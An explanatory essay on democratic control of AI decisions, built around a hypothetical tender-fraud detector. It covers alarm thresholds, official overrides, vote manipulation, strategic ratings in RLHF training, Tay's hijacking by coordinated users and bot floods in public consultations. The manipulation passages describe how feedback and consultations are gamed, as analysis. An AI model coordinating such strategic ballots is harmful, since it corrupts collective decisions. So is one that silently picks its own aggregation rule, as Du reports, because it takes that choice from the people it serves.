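Suppose the authority publishes 10,000 tenders a year and 2% of them are corrupt. The system catches 90% of the corrupt tenders and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 200 corrupt tenders, it flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 honest tenders, it flags 490.

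Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or 27%. Honest tenders outnumber corrupt ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the honest ones produces many false alarms. If the system deterred fraud and the corrupt share fell to 0.5%, about 45 alarms would be true and 498 false, so only 8% would be right. Officials might then conclude that the system had stopped working, even though it had reduced fraud.

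Simple warning signs can do much worse. Auditors often treat a tender with a single bidder as suspicious. If 23% of the authority's tenders attracted one bid, as in Albania, this test alone would flag 2,300 tenders. At least 2,100 of them would be false alarms, because only 200 tenders are corrupt.

The engineers can make the system more or less sensitive, but they can't tell the authority which setting is best. The table shows two alternatives with invented error rates.

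| Setting | Corrupt tenders caught | Corrupt tenders missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Sensitive | 194 | 6 | 1,470 | 12% |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting catches 40 more corrupt tenders and adds 392 false alarms, about 10 for each extra tender caught. Moving from the middle to the sensitive setting adds 70 false alarms for each extra tender caught. Someone who would accept at most five false alarms to catch another corrupt tender should therefore prefer the strict setting, someone who would accept 30 the middle one, and someone who would accept 100 the sensitive one.

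The authority could ask its 55 stakeholders for this number and use the median answer, since nobody can pull the median in their own direction by exaggerating. If 20 suppliers answer 5, 19 residents answer 30 and 16 auditors answer 100, the median is 30 and the authority picks the middle setting. If it asked only suppliers and auditors, the median would be 5, and the system would miss 40 more corrupt tenders a year. Choosing the threshold raises the same questions about standing and measurement as choosing a policy.

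Stakeholders can't answer sensibly until they know what follows an alarm. A private note to an officer (policy B) might take up an hour, while automatic cancellation (policy A) could bankrupt a small builder. A supplier who would tolerate 30 unnecessary notes might not tolerate even one unnecessary cancellation. The authority should choose the policy first, or ask for a separate number under each policy. It could also use different thresholds for different contracts, since missing a rigged motorway contract costs far more than missing a rigged order for chairs.

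They should also know how many alarms the auditors can examine. Suppose the auditors can examine 300 a year and take them in the order they arrive. Under the middle setting, they examine fewer than half of the 670 alarms and find about 81 corrupt tenders. Under the strict setting, they can examine all 238 alarms and find 140 corrupt tenders. A more sensitive system can therefore catch less fraud unless the authority hires more auditors or sorts the alarms by strength of evidence.

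### Who may overrule an alarm and who answers for mistakes

Most alarms will be false under the middle setting, so someone must be able to dismiss them. A corrupt official could misuse this power. Suppose the head of the authority can clear tenders alone, as policy D allows, and wants to protect five friends who rigged theirs. He clears the 490 honest tenders, as he should, and his friends' five as well, so his record looks like that of a conscientious official with a poor AI system.

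Policy E is safer in this respect because an independent auditor makes the decision. If the authority prefers policy D, it could require a second person to agree to each dismissal and have outsiders recheck a random sample. Rechecking 10% of the dismissals would have a 41% chance of including at least one of the five friends' tenders, and 30% would have an 83% chance. The outsiders must be able to reopen a case without the head's consent.

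An official can also overrule alarms less visibly, by changing the threshold. Switching the system from middle to strict would let 40 more corrupt tenders through without the official dismissing a single alert. If stakeholders voted on the threshold, nobody should be able to change it without going back to them. The same protection should cover updates to the model, since a new version can raise far fewer alarms at the same threshold.

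Whoever holds each of these powers should answer for mistakes made in using it. The people who set the threshold should answer for the overall balance between false alarms and missed fraud. The official who decides a case should answer for that decision, and the developer should answer if the system makes errors more often than it did in testing. Albania's decree at least names a responsible person, Rama, but he also controls the system and has a political interest in its success. IntelliNews reports that the government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable but has not yet settled how it will oversee tenders.

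Officials also need protection from one-sided blame. If an auditor dismisses an alarm and the tender turns out to be rigged, journalists will ask why she ignored the system, whereas probably only the supplier will complain if she blocks an honest tender. She can therefore protect her career by following every alarm, which would turn policy E into something close to automatic cancellation. Her supervisors should treat an unjustified block as a mistake too, and judge her by whether her reasons were sound when she made the decision.

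Suppliers can appeal through whatever procedure the authority provides, but even a successful appeal takes time and money. The authority could pay a fixed amount, say €500, for each false alarm that delays a tender. That would cost €49,000 a year under the strict setting, €245,000 under the middle one and €735,000 under the sensitive one. A €500 payment wouldn't fully compensate a builder who lost a season's work, but the authority would have to pay for some of the harm from false alarms out of its own budget.

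## Protecting the process from manipulation

An official could make the regional authority's system miss more corrupt tenders by removing people from the list of stakeholders, without touching the software. The system runs on its middle setting because the median stakeholder would accept 30 false alarms to catch another corrupt tender. If the official removed the 16 auditors from the list of 55, the 20 suppliers would outnumber the 19 residents and the median would drop to 5 false alarms. The system would then move to its strict setting, which misses more corrupt tenders.

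Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, counts an action as manipulation if it alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. He sorts these actions by the decision they target and by whether they change the system's design or what happens once it is in use.

| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
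| Standing | Give seats only to allies | Kill rivals or keep them from voting |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw district lines for advantage | None |

Removing the auditors leaves seats mainly for allies. As an example of suppression, Baum cites the violence that members of the Ku Klux Klan and other white Americans used to keep Black Americans from voting. Telling rivals the wrong election day is a milder form of suppression.

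Baum's institute, GCRI, briefly summarizes the paper in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which illustrates loaded questions with a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria. On the ballot, the circle for "yes" is larger than the one for "no". Forced assimilation changes the people who answer rather than the question. District lines work like the five panels, which could let policy D (freeze the tender) beat policy E (the independent auditor) without a majority.

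The last cell is empty only because Baum treats tampering with the count as a change to the design, even if a hacker does it on voting day. The authority still has to protect the count after the system starts running.

Insiders can manipulate the process more easily by choosing its rules than by hacking it. There are several ethically defensible ways to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, so designers can work out which one produces the result they want and then defend it on ethical grounds. Baum compares this to a sham election that makes a ruler look legitimate.

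Manipulation may also have happened long before anyone built the system. Baum's example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. A system that polls everyone alive today gives those values less weight than it would have without the killings. He doesn't estimate how much less, partly because imported diseases also caused many of the deaths.

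### Telling good influence from bad

Baum's definition also covers teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage, so calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether to stop it. He suggests three grounds for judging it:

- the existing social choice process supports or opposes it, for example through a law;
- it improves or worsens the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation;
- an ethical theory that doesn't depend on social choice approves or condemns it.

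Suppose somebody kills the supporters of a rival view. If only living adults have standing, the dead no longer count, so the killing doesn't break the rules on standing. A democracy's law against murder still forbids it. But a dictatorship's laws don't come from a social choice process, so condemning the killing there requires an independent ethical theory. The survivors' aggregate view is unreliable because the killer has shaped it. Baum concludes that designers need a standard that doesn't come from aggregating people's views.

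A defender of social choice could reply that the authority should use the aggregate as it stood before the interference. The authority could fix the list of stakeholders on a certain date, record their views, and ask them which kinds of campaigning they would allow. That would deal with most of the interference a procurement body is likely to face. But somebody has to choose the date, and an electorate fixed before women's suffrage would have stayed male. While male voters still opposed suffrage, the campaign for it was bad on the first ground in Baum's list and good on the second, and he doesn't explain which should prevail.

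His argument therefore still holds, though the outside standard can be quite minimal. For example, a rule that nobody may threaten, impersonate or lie to a stakeholder would let an auditor show the procurement officer six rigged tenders but would bar a supplier from making up a seventh. The rule wouldn't settle what to do about a truthful but one-sided campaign that the richest bidder pays for.

Baum also considers a hybrid, in which an AI system mainly maximises people's total welfare and follows society's views wherever doing so reduces welfare only slightly. This makes it harder for votes to lead to terrible results, but the designers must decide how much lost welfare is too much. They could also abandon social choice altogether, though they would still have to guard against people tampering with the design.

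### Two false ballots

People can also misreport their own views. With honest ballots, D beats E in the Borda count by 136 points to 134. Two stakeholders rank the policies E, C, D, B, A, so each gives D two points. If both report E, C, B, A, D instead, D loses four points and E, their first choice, wins by 134 to 132.

D's supporters can do the same. Suppose all 55 stakeholders rank whichever of D and E they prefer first and the other last, keeping the rest in their true order. The totals become 131 for C, 112 for E, 108 each for B and D, and 91 for A. C wins, although 43 of the 55 prefer D to C and 36 prefer E to C. Borda reportedly told critics that he had intended his method only for honest men.

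Black's method, which keeps the Borda count as a backup, is harder to exploit here. Honest ballots elect E, and at least six of D's supporters would have to act together to change the result. Six of the nine who rank the policies D, C, E, B, A could swap E and B, so that B beats E by 28 to 27. That creates a cycle, so the Borda count decides and D wins.

### Rules that are hard to compute

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no acceptable rule removes every opportunity for strategic voting, but Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that some rules would make these opportunities hard to find. In 1989 they proved that, for a variant of the Copeland rule, determining whether a voter can gain by casting a false ballot is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant runoff in 1991.

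The Borda count has no such protection against a lone voter. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave a simple method in which the voter gives first place to the option they want to win, then fills each lower place with any option that can take it without its total score reaching that of the first. This method produces false ballots like the one in the section on impossibility theorems, where a single supporter of B made E win by ranking E first and D last.

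Later work undermined the hope for the harder rules too. A rule that is NP-hard to manipulate in the worst case can still be easy to manipulate in ordinary elections. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed in 2008 that, with three options and random preferences, even a randomly chosen false ballot helps the voter who casts it often enough to matter. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended the result to more options in 2012. In almost every instant-runoff election Toby Walsh tested, his program quickly found a useful false ballot or proved that none existed.

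A committee choosing among five options is protected from manipulation because its members don't know how the others will vote and find it awkward to organise a conspiracy. Computational difficulty doesn't protect it, because a laptop can try all 120 possible ballots under any common voting rule. An AI proxy could reduce members' uncertainty by estimating other people's rankings from their public statements, and a shared assistant could make conspiracy easier by telling six supporters of policy D which two policies to swap on their ballots.

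This may not help the people who use it. If every stakeholder's assistant follows the same crude strategy, the group may end up with C. A secret ballot with no interim counts limits the information needed for manipulation and costs almost nothing.

### Raters who steer a model

The people who compare a language model's answers can also vote strategically. Standard training tends to rank answers by Borda count, so a rater who wants one answer to win can mark even the worst answers as better than its main rival.

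*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that one dishonest rater can do almost unlimited damage to a method that maximises the raters' average benefit. The rater does this by exaggerating her preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters each prefer a plain answer by one point, and a tenth prefers a rival answer that contains a table. By choosing the answer with a table in every comparison, she could raise the software's estimate of how much she values tables to ten points, and the rival answer would then win by ten to nine.

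Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a method that makes honesty every rater's best policy can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the achievable benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. With 20 raters, that is 5%. The reason is again the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must in effect obey one rater or choose between two fixed options.

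Their remedy is a median:

1. Estimate each rater's weight for every feature, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, so one person's exaggeration has little effect.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Raters can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain roughly halves when each rater answers four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours well. The method also assumes that developers can adjust each feature separately. This assumption fails if, for example, more cautious answers are always longer. All these results are worst-case proofs about what raters could do, so they don't show how often real raters lie.

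### Tay and the most active users

Paid raters work from a list that the developer controls, whereas Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from anyone on Twitter. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and obscene messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to write, but the case still shows that a few people can gain outsized influence by sending many messages when a system counts messages instead of people.

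Suppose 50 hostile users send 200 messages each and 950 others send five each. The hostile users are 5% of users but send 68% of the messages. Giving each user an equal say, as Baum suggests, would cut their influence to 5%. But if each of the 50 opened 40 accounts, they would control 2,000 of the 2,950 accounts, which is again 68%. An equal say per account protects the group only if somebody checks who is behind the accounts.

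### Fake participants in public consultations

Governments have the same problem when they invite comments from everyone. In 2023 the UK health department asked the public about restricting disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted every response. Of the 27,921 responses not identified as coming from bots, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

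The department caught these bots because they ticked boxes without writing comments and sent duplicates at high speed from a few internet addresses. The researchers couldn't check the department's classification or find out who was responsible, and nothing in the study shows that anyone used AI. A language model could have written a different, plausible comment for every fake respondent, so the campaigns that officials detect may not be typical of those they face.

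AI may have played a larger part in California. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area voted seven to five to reject fees on gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* adds that staff contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written. Of the five who replied, three said they had not.

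The evidence is weaker than either headline suggests. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and opposition from almost 40 local governments.

Older methods of manipulation also still work. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* cites campaigners who counted 37,824 sign-ins under duplicate names opposing a proposed tax on the rich, though duplicating names doesn't require AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on that US government website could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added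 that number to the public count. In their test, one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

The number of comments should matter less than it does. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law focuses on the arguments in comments and doesn't require agencies to consider how many arrive. An institution that uses AI to summarise comments could accidentally lose this protection against mass campaigns. If the software lists themes by how often they appear, the theme of a campaign with 20,000 reworded emails will probably come first.

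### What each defence costs and misses

| Defence | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | Effort and privacy for honest participants | Real people who sell their vote or send someone else's text |
| Random selection | Recruiting, paying and briefing a panel | Biased briefings and pressure on panel members |
| Rules that resist duplicate options | A more complicated count | Duplicate voters |
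| Audits of participants | Staff time and many unanswered messages | Fake people whose addresses the campaign controls |

Proof of personhood means checking that each participant is a distinct human, for example with an identity document. Suppose 600 real people support a policy, 400 oppose it, and 5,000 bots oppose it too. Without a check, support appears to be 10%. A check that stops 99% of the bots leaves 50 of them, so the supporters win 600 to 450. But if a third of the supporters give up because they lack the right document, they lose 400 to 450. Officials therefore need to know who gives up because of the check, as well as how many bots it stops. Planning experts quoted by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a postcode instead, which is easier for residents but also easy for a bot to supply.

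A person who uses AI to write a comment is still a real participant. SB 1159, a California bill introduced in February 2026, would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public". The clarification is sensible, but letting agencies ignore AI-generated feedback could silence a resident who opposes a road and asks a chatbot to put her reasons into good English. Agencies would do better to ask whether a comment expresses a real person's views.

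Random selection makes it much harder for an organiser to pack a consultation with supporters, because nobody can volunteer. If an organiser controls 1,000 of a region's 100,000 adults, a random panel of 200 will include about two of them, whereas all 1,000 could join an open consultation. The panel members' identities then need protection, since bribing or threatening a panel member has far more effect than doing the same to an ordinary voter.

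Voting rules such as the Schulze method stop a campaign from gaining by submitting ten versions of the same option, but they don't prevent the same voter from being counted ten times. For written comments, officials can group submissions by argument and answer each argument once, though they then lose track of how many people share a concern.

To estimate the share of unauthorised comments to within about five percentage points, an audit would need around 385 replies, far more than California's air authority received. At the authority's response rate of five in 175, that would mean writing to about 13,500 people, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Publishing the detection method lets outsiders check it but also helps the next campaign evade it. Giving the details to an independent auditor in confidence is a reasonable compromise.

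None of these checks would catch a loaded question, or an AI facilitator that shifts opinions without anyone noticing, as in the charity experiment. To test for loaded questions, the authority can randomly split its panel in half, give each half a different wording, and compare the answers. With only 55 stakeholders, this would detect only a large effect.

The authority knows its 55 stakeholders by name, so fake voters are a small risk in the stakeholder ballot. An open consultation with the region's residents is much more exposed to fake participants. The authority could use the open comments to find arguments and mistakes it has overlooked, and use a randomly selected panel to estimate how many residents agree.

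## Testing the arrangement and letting people contest it

Even if the regional authority keeps fake participants out, its system may not do what the real ones asked for. The authority can test this by changing the requests it gives the system and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Bachmann and colleagues provide a framework for such tests. They treat an AI system as a function *f* that takes a case *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, and returns an output *Y*:

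*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

For any given case this works like a voting rule, so a tester can use the axioms for voting rules. The preferences may be rankings or ordinary sentences, as long as the tester can tell which of two outputs a stakeholder would prefer. These are the main axioms:

- Anonymity: the output stays the same if two stakeholders swap preferences.
- Participation: nobody gets a worse output by stating their preferences than by staying silent.
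- Unanimity: the system never returns an output if everyone prefers another possible one.
- Majority criterion: the system never returns an output if a majority prefers another possible one.
- Pareto efficiency: the system never returns an output if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Fairness over time: no group loses again and again. For example, 20 suppliers among 55 stakeholders should be able to influence at least 36% of decisions.

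No system can meet this majority criterion when there is a Condorcet cycle. A system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity and participation, so passing those two tests proves little by itself.

AI systems are too complex and variable for anyone to prove that they satisfy the axioms, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates each one. To test unanimity, the tester can compare the system's normal output with its output when it receives no preferences. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, consulting them made the result worse.

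### A test of the tender system

Suppose the system reads the written wishes of all 55 stakeholders and recommends one of the five policies for each suspicious tender. A tester wants to know whether taking part harms the 20 suppliers, who all want the same thing in each case. She runs the system on 200 old alerts, first with all 55 stakeholders' wishes and then without the suppliers'. Including the suppliers' wishes leads to a recommendation they like better in 60 cases and one they like less in 30, and makes no difference in 110. The system seems to violate participation in those 30 cases, or 15% of the total.

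Some of this may be chance. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models the same group decision twice. The recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. If the tender system gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one particular alternative the other 10%, two runs on the same input will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). About half of those changes could look like harm to the suppliers. Running each version five times and keeping the most common answer cuts the 18% to under 2%.

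Other violations may come from the voting rule. Suppose nine stakeholders are choosing between a freeze (D), the auditor (E) and a private note (B). Five rank them D, E, B and four rank them E, B, D, so D wins both its head-to-head votes by 5 to 4. Then two suppliers who rank them B, D, E also vote. Now B beats D by 6 to 5, D beats E by 7 to 4, and E beats B by 9 to 2. Black's method settles this cycle with the Borda count, which gives E 13 points, D 12 and B 8. E wins, which is the suppliers' last choice. If they had not voted, D, their second choice, would have won.

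Black's method is still a reasonable choice, but the tester shouldn't blame the software for results that the method itself produces. She can calculate those results with an ordinary program and investigate only the cases where the AI system departs from them.

She should also rewrite all 55 sets of wishes so that everyone puts the private note first. If the system still recommends the auditor for 50 of the 200 alerts, and no law requires that, those recommendations are not based on the stakeholders' wishes.

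### When a chatbot chooses the rule

Du's main experiment shows how easily a language model can end up choosing the voting rule. Two people rated five options, and the models had to recommend one. In one case the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, 10, while D is best for whoever is less satisfied. When the user let the models decide how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

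Across 1,200 such conflicts, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time when nobody had mentioned a rule. When the user reserved the choice of rule, the models almost never recommended a single option, and instead explained which option each rule favoured and asked which rule to use. When Du specified one of the two rules, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials.

An authority that uses a language model should therefore state the rule in the model's instructions. Du's cases involved only two people and clear numbers, so perfect scores on them don't guarantee accuracy with 55 people's written wishes.

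### Decisions before the system runs

Testing a finished system comes too late to influence many important choices. Bachmann and colleagues list eight stages at which people could have a say, illustrated here with the tender system.

| Stage | What stakeholders could decide |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Whether AI should check tenders at all, and what standards it must meet first |
| Collecting data | Which past tenders and company records the developers may use |
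| Labelling | Who marks old tenders as rigged, and what happens when they disagree |
| Choosing the model | Whether to accept lower accuracy for a system that auditors can understand |
| Setting objectives | How many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch a rigged tender |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the system should follow |
| Approving deployment | Whether it has met the agreed standards |
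| Adjusting it in use | Which sources it may consult for new cases |

Most stakeholders can judge a model's consequences, such as whether an accused supplier will get an explanation it can understand, even if they can't judge the model's architecture. Bachmann and colleagues' framework doesn't cover monitoring after deployment, so the authority would have to plan that separately.

### How much power people have

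A system can respond perfectly to people's preferences while its owner remains free to switch it off. The Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has handed over, and Ovadya and colleagues, who developed it, placed Anthropic's public constitution at level 1.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example for the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The head chooses the policy |
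| 1 | Informs the decision | Stakeholders advise the head |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that applies by default | The head can veto the stakeholders' policy only on grounds fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The head must carry out the policy |
| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | Every new version of the system triggers a vote |
| 5 | Controls the process too | Stakeholders decide when and how to hold such votes |

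Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed posts on the company's platforms, operates at level 4 when it rules on individual posts and at level 1 when it advises on policy. Meta's Community Forums, which consult representative members of the public about AI, are also at level 1.

The Oversight Board, however, was not designed to represent the public. A company can reach a high level by giving power to an unsuitable group. Moving a poorly informed panel from level 1 to level 3, for example, would only commit the authority to the panel's mistakes. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself, and whether the public trusts the arrangement.

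They see a stronger case for handing over power when a decision affects outsiders, those people can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the effort. All three plausibly hold for the policy on suspicious tenders. Level 3 seems right for choosing that policy and level 4 for approving major updates, while engineers can decide how the alerts look.

### The experiment on losers' consent

A fair process should also be acceptable to those who lose. Political scientists call their acceptance losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it by showing people the experiences behind other participants' views.

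The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group took an AI interview and explored a display of other people's views. The second took only the interview, the third explored only the display, and the fourth did neither.

In the 45-minute interview, an AI voice asked people about their lives and their views on work. A language model then predicted each person's support for three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to fight inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. The predictions matched people's initial stances 82% of the time on average.

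The display charted each interviewee by predicted support and the relevance of their experiences. Participants had to open three profiles from across the range of opinion, where they could hear recordings of the interviewees. Everyone voted on the proposals and then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

The table gives the display's effects among people who hadn't taken the interview, in standard deviations.

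| Outcome | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Feeling that they had learned about the topic | 0.93 |
| Understanding how the group reached its decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 |

The effect on trust was large enough to lift an average participant above about three-quarters of those who saw no display. The last two effects are less certain, since results at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if the display made no difference. People also rated others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but weren't noticeably more curious about them or more willing to talk to them. Support for the proposals barely changed.

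The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't significantly increase trust. It also seemed to weaken the display's benefits. Among people who had taken the interview, the display raised trust by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53), probably too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. An authority that interviews its stakeholders and then shows them one another's views might see the same effect.

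The researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that average support would match the unfavourable decision, and trust still rose. An official could use the same kind of display to make a rigged decision look fair.

The participants were paid online workers with nothing at stake in the outcome, and the study can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the chart or the life stories. In 22 follow-up interviews, people asked for reasons beyond the size of the majority, a chance to vote again and a way to revise or repeal proposals.

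### Decisions by people, by AI or by both

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all in those decisions. About a third would let it assist with hiring and a quarter with parole.

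People can also become less accepting of AI as they become familiar with it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that support for human-only decisions in Switzerland rose from 18% in early 2022 to 26% in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

People seem less troubled by AI assistance when they judge a specific case. In *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), 1,205 Germans assessed decisions about where to build wind turbines. They thought officials working without AI took citizens' views into account slightly better than officials assisted by AI, but their ratings of the procedure's fairness and the result's quality did not detectably differ. By contrast, an earlier German experiment, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people consistently considered decisions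 by AI alone illegitimate.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment with over 200 people in the UK and Germany. More than 60% chose AI over a human to redistribute their earnings, but participants rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying than a human's. People who prefer AI beforehand may therefore not accept its decisions afterwards.

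The safeguards around a system may matter more than its efficiency. In a UK survey experiment on taxes, benefits and bail, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that people couldn't understand, reverse or challenge the system's decisions.

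### Is democracy more than combining preferences?

Some critics think that a system could pass all these tests and still miss what makes democracy valuable.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target and proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, which all relevant stakeholders would negotiate. This is persuasive for an overseer, because a good auditor would refuse to treat foreign companies more harshly even if 40 of the 55 stakeholders wanted that. But someone must still decide who negotiates the standards and what happens if they disagree, which again requires the three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

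Another criticism is that democracy keeps changing. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a version of this criticism that builds on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work on norms. On this account, sustaining a democracy takes laws, votes and people's daily decisions about what to tolerate, whom to criticise and whom to stop doing business with. No list of rules or preferences can cover every new situation, so an AI agent needs "normative competence", the ability to detect what its community currently disapproves of and adjust its behaviour.

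Suppose that, a year after the stakeholders vote, residents come to believe that retired officials who advise bidders are acting corruptly. No ballot mentions this, so a system that relies on the old ballots might not take the new view into account, but an auditor who reads the local newspaper would.

Repeating the vote would help, but only after a delay. An AI system that tracks changing norms could respond sooner, but someone would have to decide whose disapproval counts. If suppliers complain loudly whenever an officer blocks a tender, the system could learn that blocking tenders is wrong. Hadfield's theory partly addresses this problem, since it relies on institutions with clear, stable and open rules to settle such disputes, and on people's power to reshape those institutions.

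A third line of criticism concerns deference to machines. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, argues that citizens want others to recognise them as people whose voices count, which a machine cannot do. Even perfect transparency would not solve this problem, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He also worries that officials will gradually forget how to overrule the system. His example is the Dutch welfare scandal, in which automated checks contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that even if a machine correctly identified citizens' judgments, it would leave out deciding together and being accountable for the result.

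Distant human officials impose decisions too, so the objection also applies to them. It is strongest against policy A, where the system cancels tenders by itself, and much weaker against policy E, where a supplier can argue with an auditor. Sorota himself supports using AI to translate, summarise and organise public debate, but Wichers warns in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that democracy "was never meant to resolve our disagreements".

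Defenders of social choice can accept that democracy involves more than voting, as Bachmann and colleagues explicitly do. The defenders' best reply to critics is that combining preferences is hard to avoid. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that ordinary training already does it. Rejecting formal voting rules would leave developers to choose the method for combining preferences. But the critics are right that a good rule isn't enough if people can't challenge its results or change it.

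### A checklist for contesting the system

The authority should put these safeguards in place in roughly this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. **Published rules.** The authority should publish the list of stakeholders, the voting rule, the alarm threshold and who may change each of them. This protects against officials who choose a rule after seeing the ballots, and against a language model that picks its own. The missing procedure for SKAI's vote is the kind of gap this would expose.
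2. **Reasons for each decision.** A supplier should learn which feature of the tender caused the alarm and which records support it. This protects against arbitrary decisions and gives an appeal something to address. A fluent explanation isn't enough, since Du cites research in which models' explanations didn't clearly match their recommendations. An auditor should be able to verify the facts without the model.
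3. **Appeal to a person.** Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the supplier, with the power to change the result before the contract goes to a competitor. This protects against mistakes in individual cases and gives people someone who must answer them.
4. **Power to override.** An appeal starts only when somebody complains. The auditor should also be able to suspend the whole system at once, for example after a faulty update. This protects against errors that affect many tenders. To check that the power is real, the authority could plant 20 obvious false alarms. An auditor who approves them all has become a rubber stamp, a risk that Diella's human reviewers would face too.
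5. **Expiry dates.** Permission to use the system could lapse after two years unless stakeholders renew it. This protects against outdated preferences and growing dependence. The authority must keep enough trained staff to check tenders without the system, or it will have to renew it whatever the stakeholders think.
6. **A way to amend the rules.** People should be able to change the voting rule, the list of stakeholders and the other five safeguards. This protects against early mistakes becoming permanent. The majority required needs care. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the 55 votes, or 37, the 20 suppliers can block every change by themselves. At 60%, or 33 votes, they would need three allies. People outside the list should also be able to propose amendments, since those inside have little reason to share their votes.
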